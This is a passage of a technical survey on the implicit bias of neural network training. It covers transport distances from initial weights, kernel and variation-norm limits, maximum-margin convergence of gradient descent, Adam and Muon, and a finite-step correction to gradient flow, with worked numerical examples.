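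Unbalanced optimal transport allows mass to appear or disappear at a price. Neumayer and colleagues define the distance between two distributions on the sphere as the least $W_2$ distance between any distributions of neurons that produce them. This is a known unbalanced distance, which has the names Hellinger–Kantorovich and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao. For a single mass $a$ in one direction and a single mass $b$ at an angle $\gamma$ to it, the squared distance is

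$$a+b-2\sqrt{ab}\,\cos\gamma\quad\text{for }\gamma\le90^\circ,\qquad a+b\quad\text{for larger angles.}$$

The first expression is the law of cosines for two neurons of lengths $\sqrt a$ and $\sqrt b$. Setting $a=0$ shows that creating a mass $b$ costs $b$, and destroying it costs the same. Turning a unit mass through 60 degrees costs 1, while destroying it and creating a new one in the other direction costs 2. At 90 degrees both options cost 2. Beyond 90 degrees, shrinking one neuron to zero and growing another costs less than turning.

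If every direction lies less than 90 degrees from some initial neuron, the complexity $N$ of a function is the smallest squared unbalanced distance from the initial distribution to any distribution on the unit sphere that computes the function. Neumayer and colleagues use this form for computation because the sphere is bounded and has one dimension fewer than the space of weights.

### Why the problem is convex

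Suppose that $\mu_1$ computes $f_1$ and $\mu_2$ computes $f_2$. A network that takes half its neurons from each computes the average of the two functions. If we also mix the two optimal plans that connect $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ to $\mu_0$, we get a valid plan for the mixed network, and its cost is the average of the two costs. The best plan can only be cheaper, so

$$N\big(\tfrac12f_1+\tfrac12f_2,\mu_0\big)\le\tfrac12N(f_1,\mu_0)+\tfrac12N(f_2,\mu_0).$$

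The same argument works for other proportions. Since the loss is convex in the outputs, the objective is convex in $f$, although it isn't convex in the weights of a network of fixed width. If $\mu_0$ has a density and covers enough directions, the minimiser is unique for every $\alpha>0$. Neumayer and colleagues prove that the minimiser changes continuously with $\alpha$ and approaches a known solution at each end of the path.

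### Small initial weights and the variation norm

As $\alpha\to0$, all the neurons start at the origin, and the squared distance from the start is the mean squared size of the weights. The penalty becomes weight decay. For a ReLU neuron with output weight $w$ and hidden weights $\theta$,

$$w^2+|\theta|^2\ge2|w||\theta|,$$

with equality when the two layers have equal size. Shifting size from one layer to the other leaves the neuron's function unchanged, so the best network balances them. Hence $N$ is twice the smallest possible value of $\sum_j|a_j|$ among all the ways of writing the function as

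$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\omega_j\cdot x),\qquad|\omega_j|=1 .$$

This smallest sum is the variation norm of $f$. It is an $\ell_1$ norm with one coefficient for each possible direction of a hidden neuron. Like the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm, it favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Finding the perfect fit to $n$ training examples with the smallest variation norm is a linear programme with $n$ equations, so there is always a solution with at most $n$ active neurons, however wide the network is.

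For example, let the input $(1,0)$ have target 3 and the input $(0,1)$ have target 4. One neuron per example fits the data with coefficients 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A single neuron pointing along $(0.6,0.8)$ with coefficient 5 also fits both, and 5 is the smallest possible sum. For the new input $(1,-1)$, the pair of neurons predicts 3 and the single neuron predicts 0.

These two inputs are orthogonal. For orthogonal inputs, *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) proves that, under some conditions on the initial weights, gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation converges to a perfect fit whose weights have the smallest possible $\ell_2$ norm. In the example, that fit is the single neuron. The theorem supports the scaling path's small-$\alpha$ limit in a case where the features change completely during training.

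### Large initial weights and the kernel solution

When $\alpha$ is large, a neuron that starts at $\alpha u$ needs to move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$. Write its end point as $\alpha u+T(u)/\alpha$. The penalty is then

$$\lambda\,\frac{1+\alpha^2}{\alpha^2}\int|T(u)|^2\,d\mu_0(u),$$

which tends to $\lambda\int|T|^2d\mu_0$. The factor $1+\alpha^2$ in the objective is there to keep this limit from vanishing. The gradient of $\Phi$ doubles when the weights double, so the neuron's output is approximately

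$$\Phi\big(\alpha u+T(u)/\alpha;x\big)\approx\alpha^2\,\Phi(u;x)+\nabla_u\Phi(u;x)\cdot T(u).$$

If the initial network outputs zero, the first term averages to zero over the neurons. What remains is linear in $T$, so the problem becomes ridge regression on the features $\nabla_u\Phi(u;x)$. Its solution is the kernel solution, with

$$K(x,x')=\int\nabla_u\Phi(u;x)\cdot\nabla_u\Phi(u;x')\,d\mu_0(u).$$

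In the example with targets 3 and 4, suppose the initial neurons point evenly in all directions, each neuron's input and output weights have equal norm, and the output weights take both signs. The kernel solution then predicts 1.69 for $(1,-1)$, between the predictions of the two sparse networks.

### Comparing the path with gradient descent

Neumayer and colleagues compared the scaling path with gradient descent on ten points in a square with labels $+1$ and $-1$. They computed the scaling path by solving the convex problem numerically, using a slightly smoothed transport cost and a grid of 62,500 hidden directions. They ran gradient descent to convergence on 125,000 ReLU neurons, two for each grid direction with output weights of opposite sign.

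For large initial weights, the two methods produced very similar functions, and both approached the kernel solution. The difference between the functions grew as the scale fell and was clear at the smallest scales. The table compares the penalty $(1+\alpha^2)W_2^2$ of the two solutions when both start at the same scale.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Smallest penalty found | Penalty where gradient descent ends | Excess |
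|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.0 | 93.6 | 25% |
| 1 | 126 | 153 | 21% |
| 10 | 727 | 950 | 31% |
| 24 | 338 | 574 | 70% |
| 66 | 279 | 287 | 3% |

At every scale, gradient descent ended further from its initial weights than it had to, although the smoothing and the grid may account for some of the excess. The excess is largest at intermediate scales, where neither limit applies.

Neumayer and colleagues also measured each trained network's distance from the starting points of the other runs. At large scales, the network closest to a given start was always the one that had started there. This is a weak test, because neurons with large initial weights hardly move. At $\alpha=66$, for instance, the network that had started at scale 48 has a penalty of 1.40 million, almost the same as the 1.41 million between the two starting distributions. At the five smallest scales, from 0.1 to 3.3, the closest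 network was always the one that had started at 0.33.

The scaling path is a proxy for training. Neumayer and colleagues prove what its two endpoints are and that it joins them continuously, but no one has proved that gradient descent follows the path between them. They doubted that the path and gradient descent are tightly connected for nonlinear networks.

### A proxy that becomes sparse too quickly

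The diagonal linear network shows that distance from the initial weights can match the penalty of gradient flow in the limits of small and large $\alpha$ and still be wrong in between. Each coefficient is a product $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, and every pair $(u_i,v_i)$ starts at $(\sqrt2\,\alpha,0)$. We again use the input $(1,2)$ with target 5, and compare the perfect fit whose weights are closest to this start with the end point of gradient flow.

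| $\alpha$ | Nearest perfect fit | End point of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | (1.000, 2.000) |
| 1 | (0.633, 2.184) | (0.813, 2.094) |
| 0.1 | (0.016, 2.492) | (0.110, 2.445) |
| 0.01 | (0.0002, 2.4999) | (0.011, 2.494) |

As $\alpha$ decreases, both columns go from the $\ell_2$ solution to the $\ell_1$ solution, $(0,2.5)$, but the small coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^2$ in the nearest fit and only in proportion to $\alpha$ under gradient flow. For the new input $(1,0)$ at $\alpha=0.1$, the prediction is 0.016 with the nearest fit and 0.110 with gradient flow.

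With input $(1,1.1)$, the small coefficient of the nearest fit still shrinks as $\alpha^2$, so making it ten times smaller requires an $\alpha$ about 3.2 times smaller. Under gradient flow, the same reduction requires an $\alpha$ some 300,000 times smaller. Relying on the nearest fit would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that ordinary initial weights are small enough to produce sparse solutions here.

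### Why training misses the nearest fit

Whittle and colleagues study the same gap for networks in the feature-learning regime. Their smallest example is the model $\theta_1\theta_2x$ with input and target 1. When the initial weights are $(1.5,0)$, gradient flow ends at $(1.622,0.617)$, a squared distance of 0.395 away, while the nearest perfect fit is $(1.703,0.587)$, at a squared distance of 0.386.

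The gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights is $(\theta_2,\theta_1)$. The displacement from the start to the nearest fit must be parallel to the gradient at that fit, because otherwise moving along the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=1$ would bring the weights closer to the start. Here the displacement is $(0.203,0.587)$, which is 0.345 times the gradient $(0.587,1.703)$. Gradient flow also moves parallel to $(\theta_2,\theta_1)$ at every moment, but this vector turns from vertical at the start towards the diagonal. The total displacement combines movements in all these directions, so it is generally not parallel to the gradient at the end point.

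In the kernel regime the model's gradients do not change, and gradient flow ends at the fit nearest the initial weights. Whittle and colleagues state as a theorem that the flow's endpoint and the nearest fit differ in the feature-learning regime, but their proof shows this only for typical cases. One exception is the flow from $(0.5,0.5)$, which moves along the diagonal to the nearest fit, $(1,1)$, although the model's gradient grows during training. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives another, a single neuron with a strictly monotonic activation. Its gradients change in size but always lie in the span of the training inputs, and the flow still ends at the nearest fit. The endpoint and the nearest fit differ only when the directions available to training change.

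If the gradients don't change much, training can't end much further from the initial weights than the nearest fit. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) proves a result of this kind for gradient descent and SGD, under conditions on the loss near the starting point. To see why for gradient flow with squared error, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, and suppose its singular values stay between $c$ and $C$. Each unit of distance along the flow reduces the length of the error vector by at least $c$, and no path can reduce it by more than $C$ per unit. The flow's path is therefore at most $C/c$ times as long as the distance to the nearest fit.

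In the example, $c=1.5$ and $C\approx1.80$, so the factor is 1.20. The actual path has length 0.632, only 1.7% more than the distance to the nearest fit.

The example also shows that even a tiny penalty on distance from the start, $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, moves the solution. Training first reaches a point near $(1.622,0.617)$, where the loss is almost zero. The penalty then slowly moves the weights along the curve to $(1.703,0.587)$, whereas ordinary weight decay moves them to $(1,1)$. In this model the drift doesn't affect predictions, since every point on the curve computes the same function. In a larger network, it can change predictions on new inputs while the training outputs stay fixed. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes helps. In grokking, test performance improves long after the network has fitted its training set, and they attribute the cases that weight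 decay causes to this drift.

### The least energy and geodesic ridge

Whittle and colleagues then look for a penalty that leaves the end point of gradient flow unchanged. Let $g(\theta)$ be the list of outputs on the training inputs. Gradient flow always has a velocity of the form $J^\top v$ for some vector $v$, which means that it moves only in directions that change the training outputs. They define the energy of a list of outputs $z$ as

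$$E(z)=\min\int_0^1|\dot\theta|^2\,dt ,$$

where the paths start at $\theta_0$, have velocities of this form, and end at a particular setting of the weights with outputs $z$. This is the kinetic energy of the Benamou–Brenier formula for a single particle that can move only in certain directions.

Many settings of the weights give the outputs $z$, so we have to choose one to define the penalty. Let $\theta^*$ be the perfect fit that gradient flow reaches from $\theta_0$. Whittle and colleagues consider the surface of points that allowed paths can reach from $\theta_0$ and from which gradient flow would reach $\theta^*$. Near $\theta^*$, this surface contains exactly one point for each list of outputs, and they use the one with outputs $z$.

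Geodesic ridge is the penalty

$$d^2(\theta,\theta_0)=E(g(\theta))+D(\theta)^2,$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the length of the shortest route from the chosen point to $\theta$ along which the training outputs do not change. In the kernel regime the surface is flat, the two terms add up by Pythagoras' theorem, and the penalty is the ordinary squared distance from the start.

In the model $\theta_1\theta_2x$, the surface is the curve that gradient flow follows, $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2=2.25$.

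| Perfect fit | Squared straight-line distance from (1.5, 0) | Geodesic ridge |
|---|---|---|
| (1.703, 0.587), the nearest fit | 0.386 | 0.407 |
| (1.622, 0.617), where the flow ends | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| (1, 1) | 1.250 | 0.941 |

Geodesic ridge is lowest at the end point of gradient flow. Whittle and colleagues prove that this holds in general near $\theta^*$, so adding the penalty with a vanishing strength does not move the solution. They assume smooth activations and singular values of $J$ that stay between two positive constants near the perfect fits. To check the second assumption, they trained networks with two hidden layers and widths from 64 to 16,384 on 16 points of a noisy sine curve. The smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^\top$ stayed away from zero at every width.

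### Arc ridge and early stopping

Geodesic distances are too expensive to compute for a large network. Whittle and colleagues replace them with arc ridge, the squared length of the training path itself. Under exact gradient flow, the path stays on the surface, so

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\ \le\ d^2(\theta,\theta_0)\ \le\ \Big(\int_0^T|\dot\theta|\,dt\Big)^2 .$$

In the example, the first quantity is 0.395. The other two are both 0.400 because, with a single training example, the surface is just the path. In larger problems, arc ridge can exceed geodesic ridge, and it doesn't reduce to ordinary ridge even in the kernel regime. For example, with the loss $\frac12(\theta_1^2+4\theta_2^2)$, the path from $(1,1)$ to the minimum has a squared length of about 2.56, whereas the squared straight-line distance is 2.

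Let $s$ be the length of the path so far. Moving the current point a little further in the direction of travel increases $s^2$ at the rate $2s$, so the penalty's gradient points exactly against the descent direction. The total gradient is

$$\Big(1-\frac{2\lambda s}{|\nabla L|}\Big)\nabla L .$$

While the bracket is positive, the weights follow the same path as without the penalty, but more slowly. They stop when $2\lambda s=|\nabla L|$, so arc ridge is a rule for early stopping. With the loss $(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, training from $(1.5,0)$ stops when the output is 0.964 instead of 1. Whittle and colleagues suggest $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, which would remove the need for a validation set.

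The equivalence depends on exact gradient flow. With small random batches, the weights move back and forth, and the path length keeps growing even when they make little progress. Arc ridge then stops training sooner than the theory suggests.

### The face and review experiments

Whittle and colleagues compared weight decay, distance from the initial weights and arc ridge on two tasks. They fine-tuned ResNet18, an image network, to predict a person's age from a photograph in the UTKFace dataset, and DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star rating of a Yelp review. For both tasks, they replaced the last layer and trained all the weights.

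| | UTKFace | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the training targets (standard deviation) | 0.3 years | 0.1, on a transformed rating scale |
| Training length | 50 epochs | at least 20 epochs, extended while validation loss improved |
| Random seeds | 3 | 2 |
| Base learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Learning rate at the strongest penalty | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

They plotted the test error against the strength of each penalty but did not tabulate the values. With strong penalties, the error rose sharply for weight decay and for distance from the initial weights, but only mildly for arc ridge. With weak penalties, all three performed similarly.

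Their theory predicts the first result, but there are other possible explanations. Strong weight decay shrinks pretrained weights towards zero, which would damage the network whatever the geometry of training. The penalised runs also used early stopping with a validation set, while the unpenalised baseline did not, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of a penalty from that of early stopping. The experiments also didn't match the theory exactly, because ResNet18 uses ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and the UTKFace training used random batches of 128 images with momentum.

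The experiments also do not show how gradient descent selects among perfect fits. They test the effect of adding a penalty to training, and Whittle and colleagues did not compute geodesic ridge for either network.

### A surface that depends on the answer

All perfect fits have outputs $y$, so the term $E(y)$ in geodesic ridge is the same for all of them. Only $D(\theta)^2$ varies, and it is the squared distance from $\theta^*$ along the set of perfect fits. Gradient flow therefore selects the perfect fit with the smallest geodesic ridge, but this only means that it selects the one closest to $\theta^*$, where it ends. The penalty describes the choice correctly, but we can't use it to predict the choice, because we have to know $\theta^*$ to define the surface.

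Sometimes we can find the surface without running the flow. In the model $\theta_1\theta_2x$, the starting point alone sets the value of the conserved quantity $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$, which determines the curve. The curve is the same for every positive target, so it predicts the end point for targets we haven't trained on. This prediction relies on the conserved quantity, and measuring distance adds nothing to it.

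A wide ReLU network has too few conserved quantities to determine which perfect fit training reaches. With one hidden layer, each neuron has one known conserved quantity, the difference $|\theta|^2-w^2$ between the squared sizes of its hidden and output weights. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 101,000 weights. If 10,000 training examples impose independent conditions, the perfect fits form a set of dimension 91,000. Fixing the 1,000 conserved quantities reduces the dimension only to 90,000.

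## Classification, where the weights grow without limit

Under squared error, a network can fit its training set exactly at a finite distance from its initial weights, so we could ask which exact fit was nearest. Most classifiers instead use the logistic loss or cross-entropy, its version for more than two classes. These losses approach zero only as the weights grow without limit.

### A loss with no minimum

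Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of the output $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The logistic loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which is positive for every finite output. If a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$ classifies every training example correctly, doubling $w$ doubles every $yf(x)$ and lowers the loss. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the loss has an infimum of zero that no $w$ attains.

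The gradient is never zero, because moving along any separating direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient towards zero, which it can do only by sending the weights to infinity. The predicted class depends only on the direction $w/\|w\|$, so we want to know where this direction settles.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction of maximum margin. With $z_i=y_ix_i$, the margin of $w$ is the smallest value of $z_i\cdot w/\|w\|$, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The margin is largest in the direction of $\hat w$, the shortest vector with $z_i\cdot\hat w\ge1$ for every example, which is also the solution of a classical support vector machine.

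To see why, replace the logistic loss by $e^{-z_i\cdot w}$, which it approaches for large outputs. Then

$$-\nabla L(w)=\sum_i e^{-z_i\cdot w}\,z_i .$$

Suppose $w$ has length $r$ and direction $u$. If one example has $z\cdot u=1$ and another has $z\cdot u=1.1$, then at $r=100$ the second contributes about $1/22{,}000$ as much to the gradient as the first. In the limit, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, contribute, so $u$ must be a combination of them with non-negative coefficients. This is the optimality condition for $\hat w$, and it is sufficient because the margin problem is convex for a linear model.

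The exponential also sets the speed. If $w=\hat w\log t$, each support vector has a factor $e^{-\log t}=1/t$, which matches the velocity $\hat w/t$. The theorem is

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest. It holds for every starting point and every sufficiently small step size.

With $z_1=(1,0)$ and $z_2=(0,0.5)$ we can solve the flow exactly. From $w=(0,0)$ it gives $w_1=\ln(1+t)$ and $w_2=2\ln(1+t/4)$, while $\hat w=(1,2)$.

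| Time $t$ | Loss | Weights | $w_2/w_1$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | (2.40, 2.51) | 1.04 | 0.361 |
| $10^2$ | 0.048 | (4.62, 6.52) | 1.41 | 0.408 |
| $10^4$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | (9.21, 15.65) | 1.70 | 0.431 |
| $10^8$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ | (18.42, 34.07) | 1.85 | 0.440 |
| $10^{16}$ | $5\times10^{-16}$ | (36.84, 70.91) | 1.92 | 0.444 |
| limit | 0 | infinite | 2 | 0.447 |

The loss falls as $1/t$, but the error in the weights' direction falls only as $1/\log t$. The ratio would not reach 1.99 until about $t=10^{120}$. This delay can change predictions. For example, the model assigns the new input $(1.9,-1)$ to the positive class until $t\approx10^{12}$ and to the negative class after that.

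### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of degree $D$ if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^D$. ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections are homogeneous, with $D$ equal to the number of layers. Their normalised margin is the smallest $y_if(x_i;\theta)/\|\theta\|^D$, and maximising it is equivalent to solving

$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i;\theta)\ge1\text{ for all }i .$$

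Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that once the total exponential loss $L$ is below 1, so that every example is on the right side, the smoothed margin $\log(1/L)/\|\theta\|^D$ never falls again under gradient flow. A shorter proof comes from Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*. Let $q_i=y_if(x_i;\theta)$. Homogeneity gives $\theta\cdot\nabla q_i=Dq_i$, and $e^{-q_i}\le L$ means that each $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/L)$. Hence

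$$\|\theta\|\,\|\nabla L\|\ \ge\ -\theta\cdot\nabla L=D\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i\ \ge\ D\,L\log\frac1L .$$

Since the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1L=\frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{L\log(1/L)}\ \ge\ D\,\frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|\theta\|}\ \ge\ D\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\| ,$$

which says that $\log(1/L)$ grows at least as fast, in proportion, as $\|\theta\|^D$.

Lyu and Li also proved that the loss tends to zero, that $\|\theta\|$ grows as $(\log t)^{1/D}$, and that any limit of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, as a point with zero gradient does in an unconstrained problem. They left open whether the direction converges, and gave a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence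 and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction does converge for networks built from the usual linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, by showing that the path of $\theta/\|\theta\|$ has finite length.

### What a stationary point guarantees

Suppose the diagonal network $u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2$ is trained on one positive example, $(1,2)$. If the second pair of weights starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and training sends the first pair to infinity along $u_1=v_1$. The normalised margin is then $\tfrac12$, but the second pair alone would give 1. The limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the margin but is not a local optimum. Setting $u_2=v_2=\varepsilon$ adds $2\varepsilon^2$ to the output, so the first pair can shrink while the output stays at 1, and the total squared length of the weights falls from 2 to $2-2\varepsilon^2$.

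Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, worked out when this can happen.

| Network | The KKT point that training reaches |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | is a global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights, no hidden neuron with zero incoming weights | is a global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights, every neuron receiving non-zero input on every example | is a local optimum, perhaps not global |
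| Two-layer fully connected ReLU, no further condition | may not be a local optimum |
| Two-layer with shared weights, such as a convolutional network | may not be a local optimum |

Most of their counterexamples need a special starting point, like the zero pair above, but for fully connected ReLU networks there is a data set on which random initialisation leads to a bad point with positive probability.

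### Infinitely wide networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for two-layer networks in the mean-field limit. The limiting classifier maximises the smallest $y_if(x_i)$ among all functions whose variation norm (the smallest total size of the coefficients needed to write the function with unit-length neurons) is at most 1. This maximum is global, even though the training loss is not convex in the weights.

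For example, suppose $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both positive. Two ReLU neurons, one pointing along each input and each with coefficient $\tfrac12$, give a margin of 0.5. A single neuron pointing along the diagonal, with coefficient 1, gives a margin of 0.707, so it is the solution given by the theorem.

This happens because neurons grow at different rates in different directions. Let $p_i$ be the share of the gradient that example $i$ contributes. In a suitably rescaled time, a neuron with unit direction $\omega$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\sum_ip_iy_i\Phi(\omega;x_i)$. If the $p_i$ converge, the directions with the highest rate outgrow all others and end up with all the mass. Having mass only on these directions is also the optimality condition for the margin problem. The argument needs some initial mass near every direction, so the theorem assumes a starting distribution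 that covers the whole sphere. If all neurons started at the same point, they would also end at a single point.

The theorem also assumes that the shares $p_i$ and the distribution of directions converge, which remains unproved. It requires a differentiable activation, so it covers squared ReLU but not ReLU. For ReLU, Chizat and Bach have only a partial result, under an assumption they call "arguably too strong". No convergence rate is known in time or in width.

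### From a distance to a norm

Most of the transport quantities from earlier sections are no longer meaningful here. The neurons' mean squared size grows like $\log t$, so the $W_2$ distance from initialisation is infinite in the limit for every classifier that training could approach. The kinetic energy stays finite because it equals the fall in the loss. In the two-weight example it totals exactly 2 over infinite time, even though the weights travel infinitely far.

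The slope-weighted distance gives all perfect fits the same value under squared error, and in classification it also fails to distinguish between separating directions. At radius $r$ the slope is of order $e^{-cr}$ for some $c>0$, so moving from one separating direction to another adds a distance of about $re^{-cr}$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows.

Distance from the start can still rank classifiers if we require every $y_if(x_i)$ to be at least $M$ and then let $M$ grow. By the scaling relation for Neumayer and colleagues' complexity $N$, requiring outputs $M$ times larger is equivalent to starting from weights $\sqrt M$ times smaller. As $M\to\infty$, the ranking therefore approaches the one given by the variation norm, which is the small-weight limit of their scaling path and also the norm in Chizat and Bach's theorem. At finite $M$, however, training need not pass through the network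 closest to the start that meets the requirement.

The effect of the starting point fades for the same reason, but slowly. In the two-weight example, starting at $(3,0)$ gives $w_1=\ln(e^3+t)$, and by $t=10^4$ the lead of 3 has shrunk to 0.002. A third weight that no training example uses would never change. If it starts at 3, it tilts $w$ by about 9 degrees at $t=10^4$ and still by 4 degrees at $t=10^8$.

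### Each optimiser has its own margin

Steepest descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of length, so the direction depends on how we measure length. The $\ell_2$ norm gives gradient descent. The $\ell_1$ norm gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest absolute gradient. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures a step by its largest absolute change in any weight. It gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same absolute amount.

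The proof that the margin rises works for any norm, with the gradient measured in the matching dual norm. Tsilivis and colleagues used it to show that each method increases the margin in its own norm, and that limits of the direction are KKT points of the margin problem in that norm. For a linear model with the single positive example $(1,2)$, the three methods head in three directions:

| Method | Direction | Output per unit of $\ell_1$ norm | Per unit of $\ell_2$ norm | Per unit of $\ell_\infty$ norm |
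|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.50 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | **3.00** |

Sign descent puts the new input $(3,-2)$ in the positive class, and the other two put it in the negative class.

Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size, so its steps resemble sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all 1. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) reports that Adam's direction converges to a KKT point for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and that Muon's converges to a KKT point for the norm given by the largest singular value across all weight matrices.

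They assume that the direction converges with a positive margin and that the learning rate decays, faster than $t^{-1/2}$ for a two-layer network. They also assume that either the activation is smooth or the pattern of active neurons eventually stops changing, which did not seem to happen in their ReLU runs. They trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent and Muon each reached the largest margin in the norm predicted for it, as did Adam and sign descent with momentum as a pair, with both ReLU and squared ReLU.

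The $\ell_\infty$ result for Adam leaves out the small constant that practical versions add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent, which is why earlier proofs that included the constant found an $\ell_2$ margin. In one run on a pair of MNIST digits, Tsilivis and colleagues saw Adam first raise the $\ell_\infty$ margin and shift to the $\ell_2$ margin only when the loss was below about $10^{-7}$, so the $\ell_\infty$ result describes ordinary runs better.

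*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves the corresponding result for training that follows a mirror flow on the weights. The norm comes from the potential's horizon function, which describes the shape of the potential's level sets far from the origin. For the arcsinh potential of diagonal networks, the horizon function is the $\ell_1$ norm whatever the scale parameter. Under the logistic loss, the coefficients outgrow any initial scale, so even a diagonal network with a large initialisation eventually acquires an $\ell_1$ bias.

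For a two-layer network, a potential that grows like the weights to the power $\alpha$ favours a small value of $\sum_j|a_j|^{\alpha/2}$, where $a_j$ is the strength of neuron $j$. Gradient flow has $\alpha=2$, which gives the sum $\sum_j|a_j|$ used in the variation norm. Splitting one neuron of strength 1 into two of strength $\tfrac12$ raises the sum from 1 to 1.41 for the arcsinh potential ($\alpha=1$) and lowers it to 0.71 for $\alpha=3$. In experiments with a three-neuron teacher and students of width 100, the arcsinh potential concentrated the weight on a few neurons, while the potential with $\alpha=3$ kept many active.

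### Margins at realistic training times

Gradient descent can take far longer than any actual run to approach the limit. For the arcsinh potential with scale $\lambda$ and $n$ weights, Jacobs and Montúfar estimate that the $\ell_1$ shape appears only after a time of order $\exp((\sqrt\lambda\,n)^D)$, where $D$ is the number of layers. With two layers and $\sqrt\lambda\,n=10$, this time is of order $e^{100}$. They recommend $\lambda=1/n^2$ to avoid the delay.

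Gradient flow can be as slow. If the diagonal network above starts at $u_1=v_1=1$ and $u_2=v_2=0.1$ instead of zero, the first pair grows as $e^s$ and the second as $0.1e^{2s}$, where $s$ increases with training time. The second pair therefore eventually dominates, and the margin approaches its maximum. But the pairs become equal only when $e^s=10$, by which time the output is 300 and the loss is about $10^{-130}$. At a loss of $10^{-4}$, the second coefficient is still only 8% of the first.

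Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$ and the loss fell below $10^{-800}$, which is too small to store in double precision.

Chizat and Bach trained a wide ReLU network from large initial weights with a small step size. Its classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, and only later the one for the variation norm. A run that stops in between has the bias of the kernel regime, even though the theorem gives the variation-norm solution in the limit of infinite training time.

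Soudry and colleagues followed a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 long after it had fitted the training set:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory predicts this, because growing weights make the network more confident about the images it still gets wrong. A rising validation loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training. But nearly all the improvement came before the training error reached zero, and the last 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 points.

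Tsilivis and colleagues directly tested whether the late rise in margin matters. They trained ReLU networks to imitate a sparse teacher, a task that suits coordinate descent. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent once the network reached perfect training accuracy improved test accuracy only marginally, and using coordinate descent from the start helped considerably more. They concluded that early training, before any margin theorem applies, is important for how well the network predicts.

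## How step size and noise alter the cost

Real training departs from gradient flow because it takes finite steps and usually computes each one from a small random batch. The departure is greatest early in training, when gradients are largest.

### The correction for a finite step

Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and second-derivative matrix of the loss at the current weights $\theta$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta-\eta g$. Gradient flow run for time $\eta$ moves them to $\theta-\eta g+\tfrac12\eta^2Hg$, up to terms of order $\eta^3$, by the same expansion as for short training.

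To find a flow that matches the step more closely, add a small correction $\eta c$ to the velocity $-g$. After time $\eta$ the corrected flow is at $\theta-\eta g+\eta^2(c+\tfrac12Hg)$, which agrees with the step if $c=-\tfrac12Hg$. Since $\nabla|\nabla L|^2=2Hg$, the corrected flow is gradient flow on a modified loss,

$$\tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2 .$$

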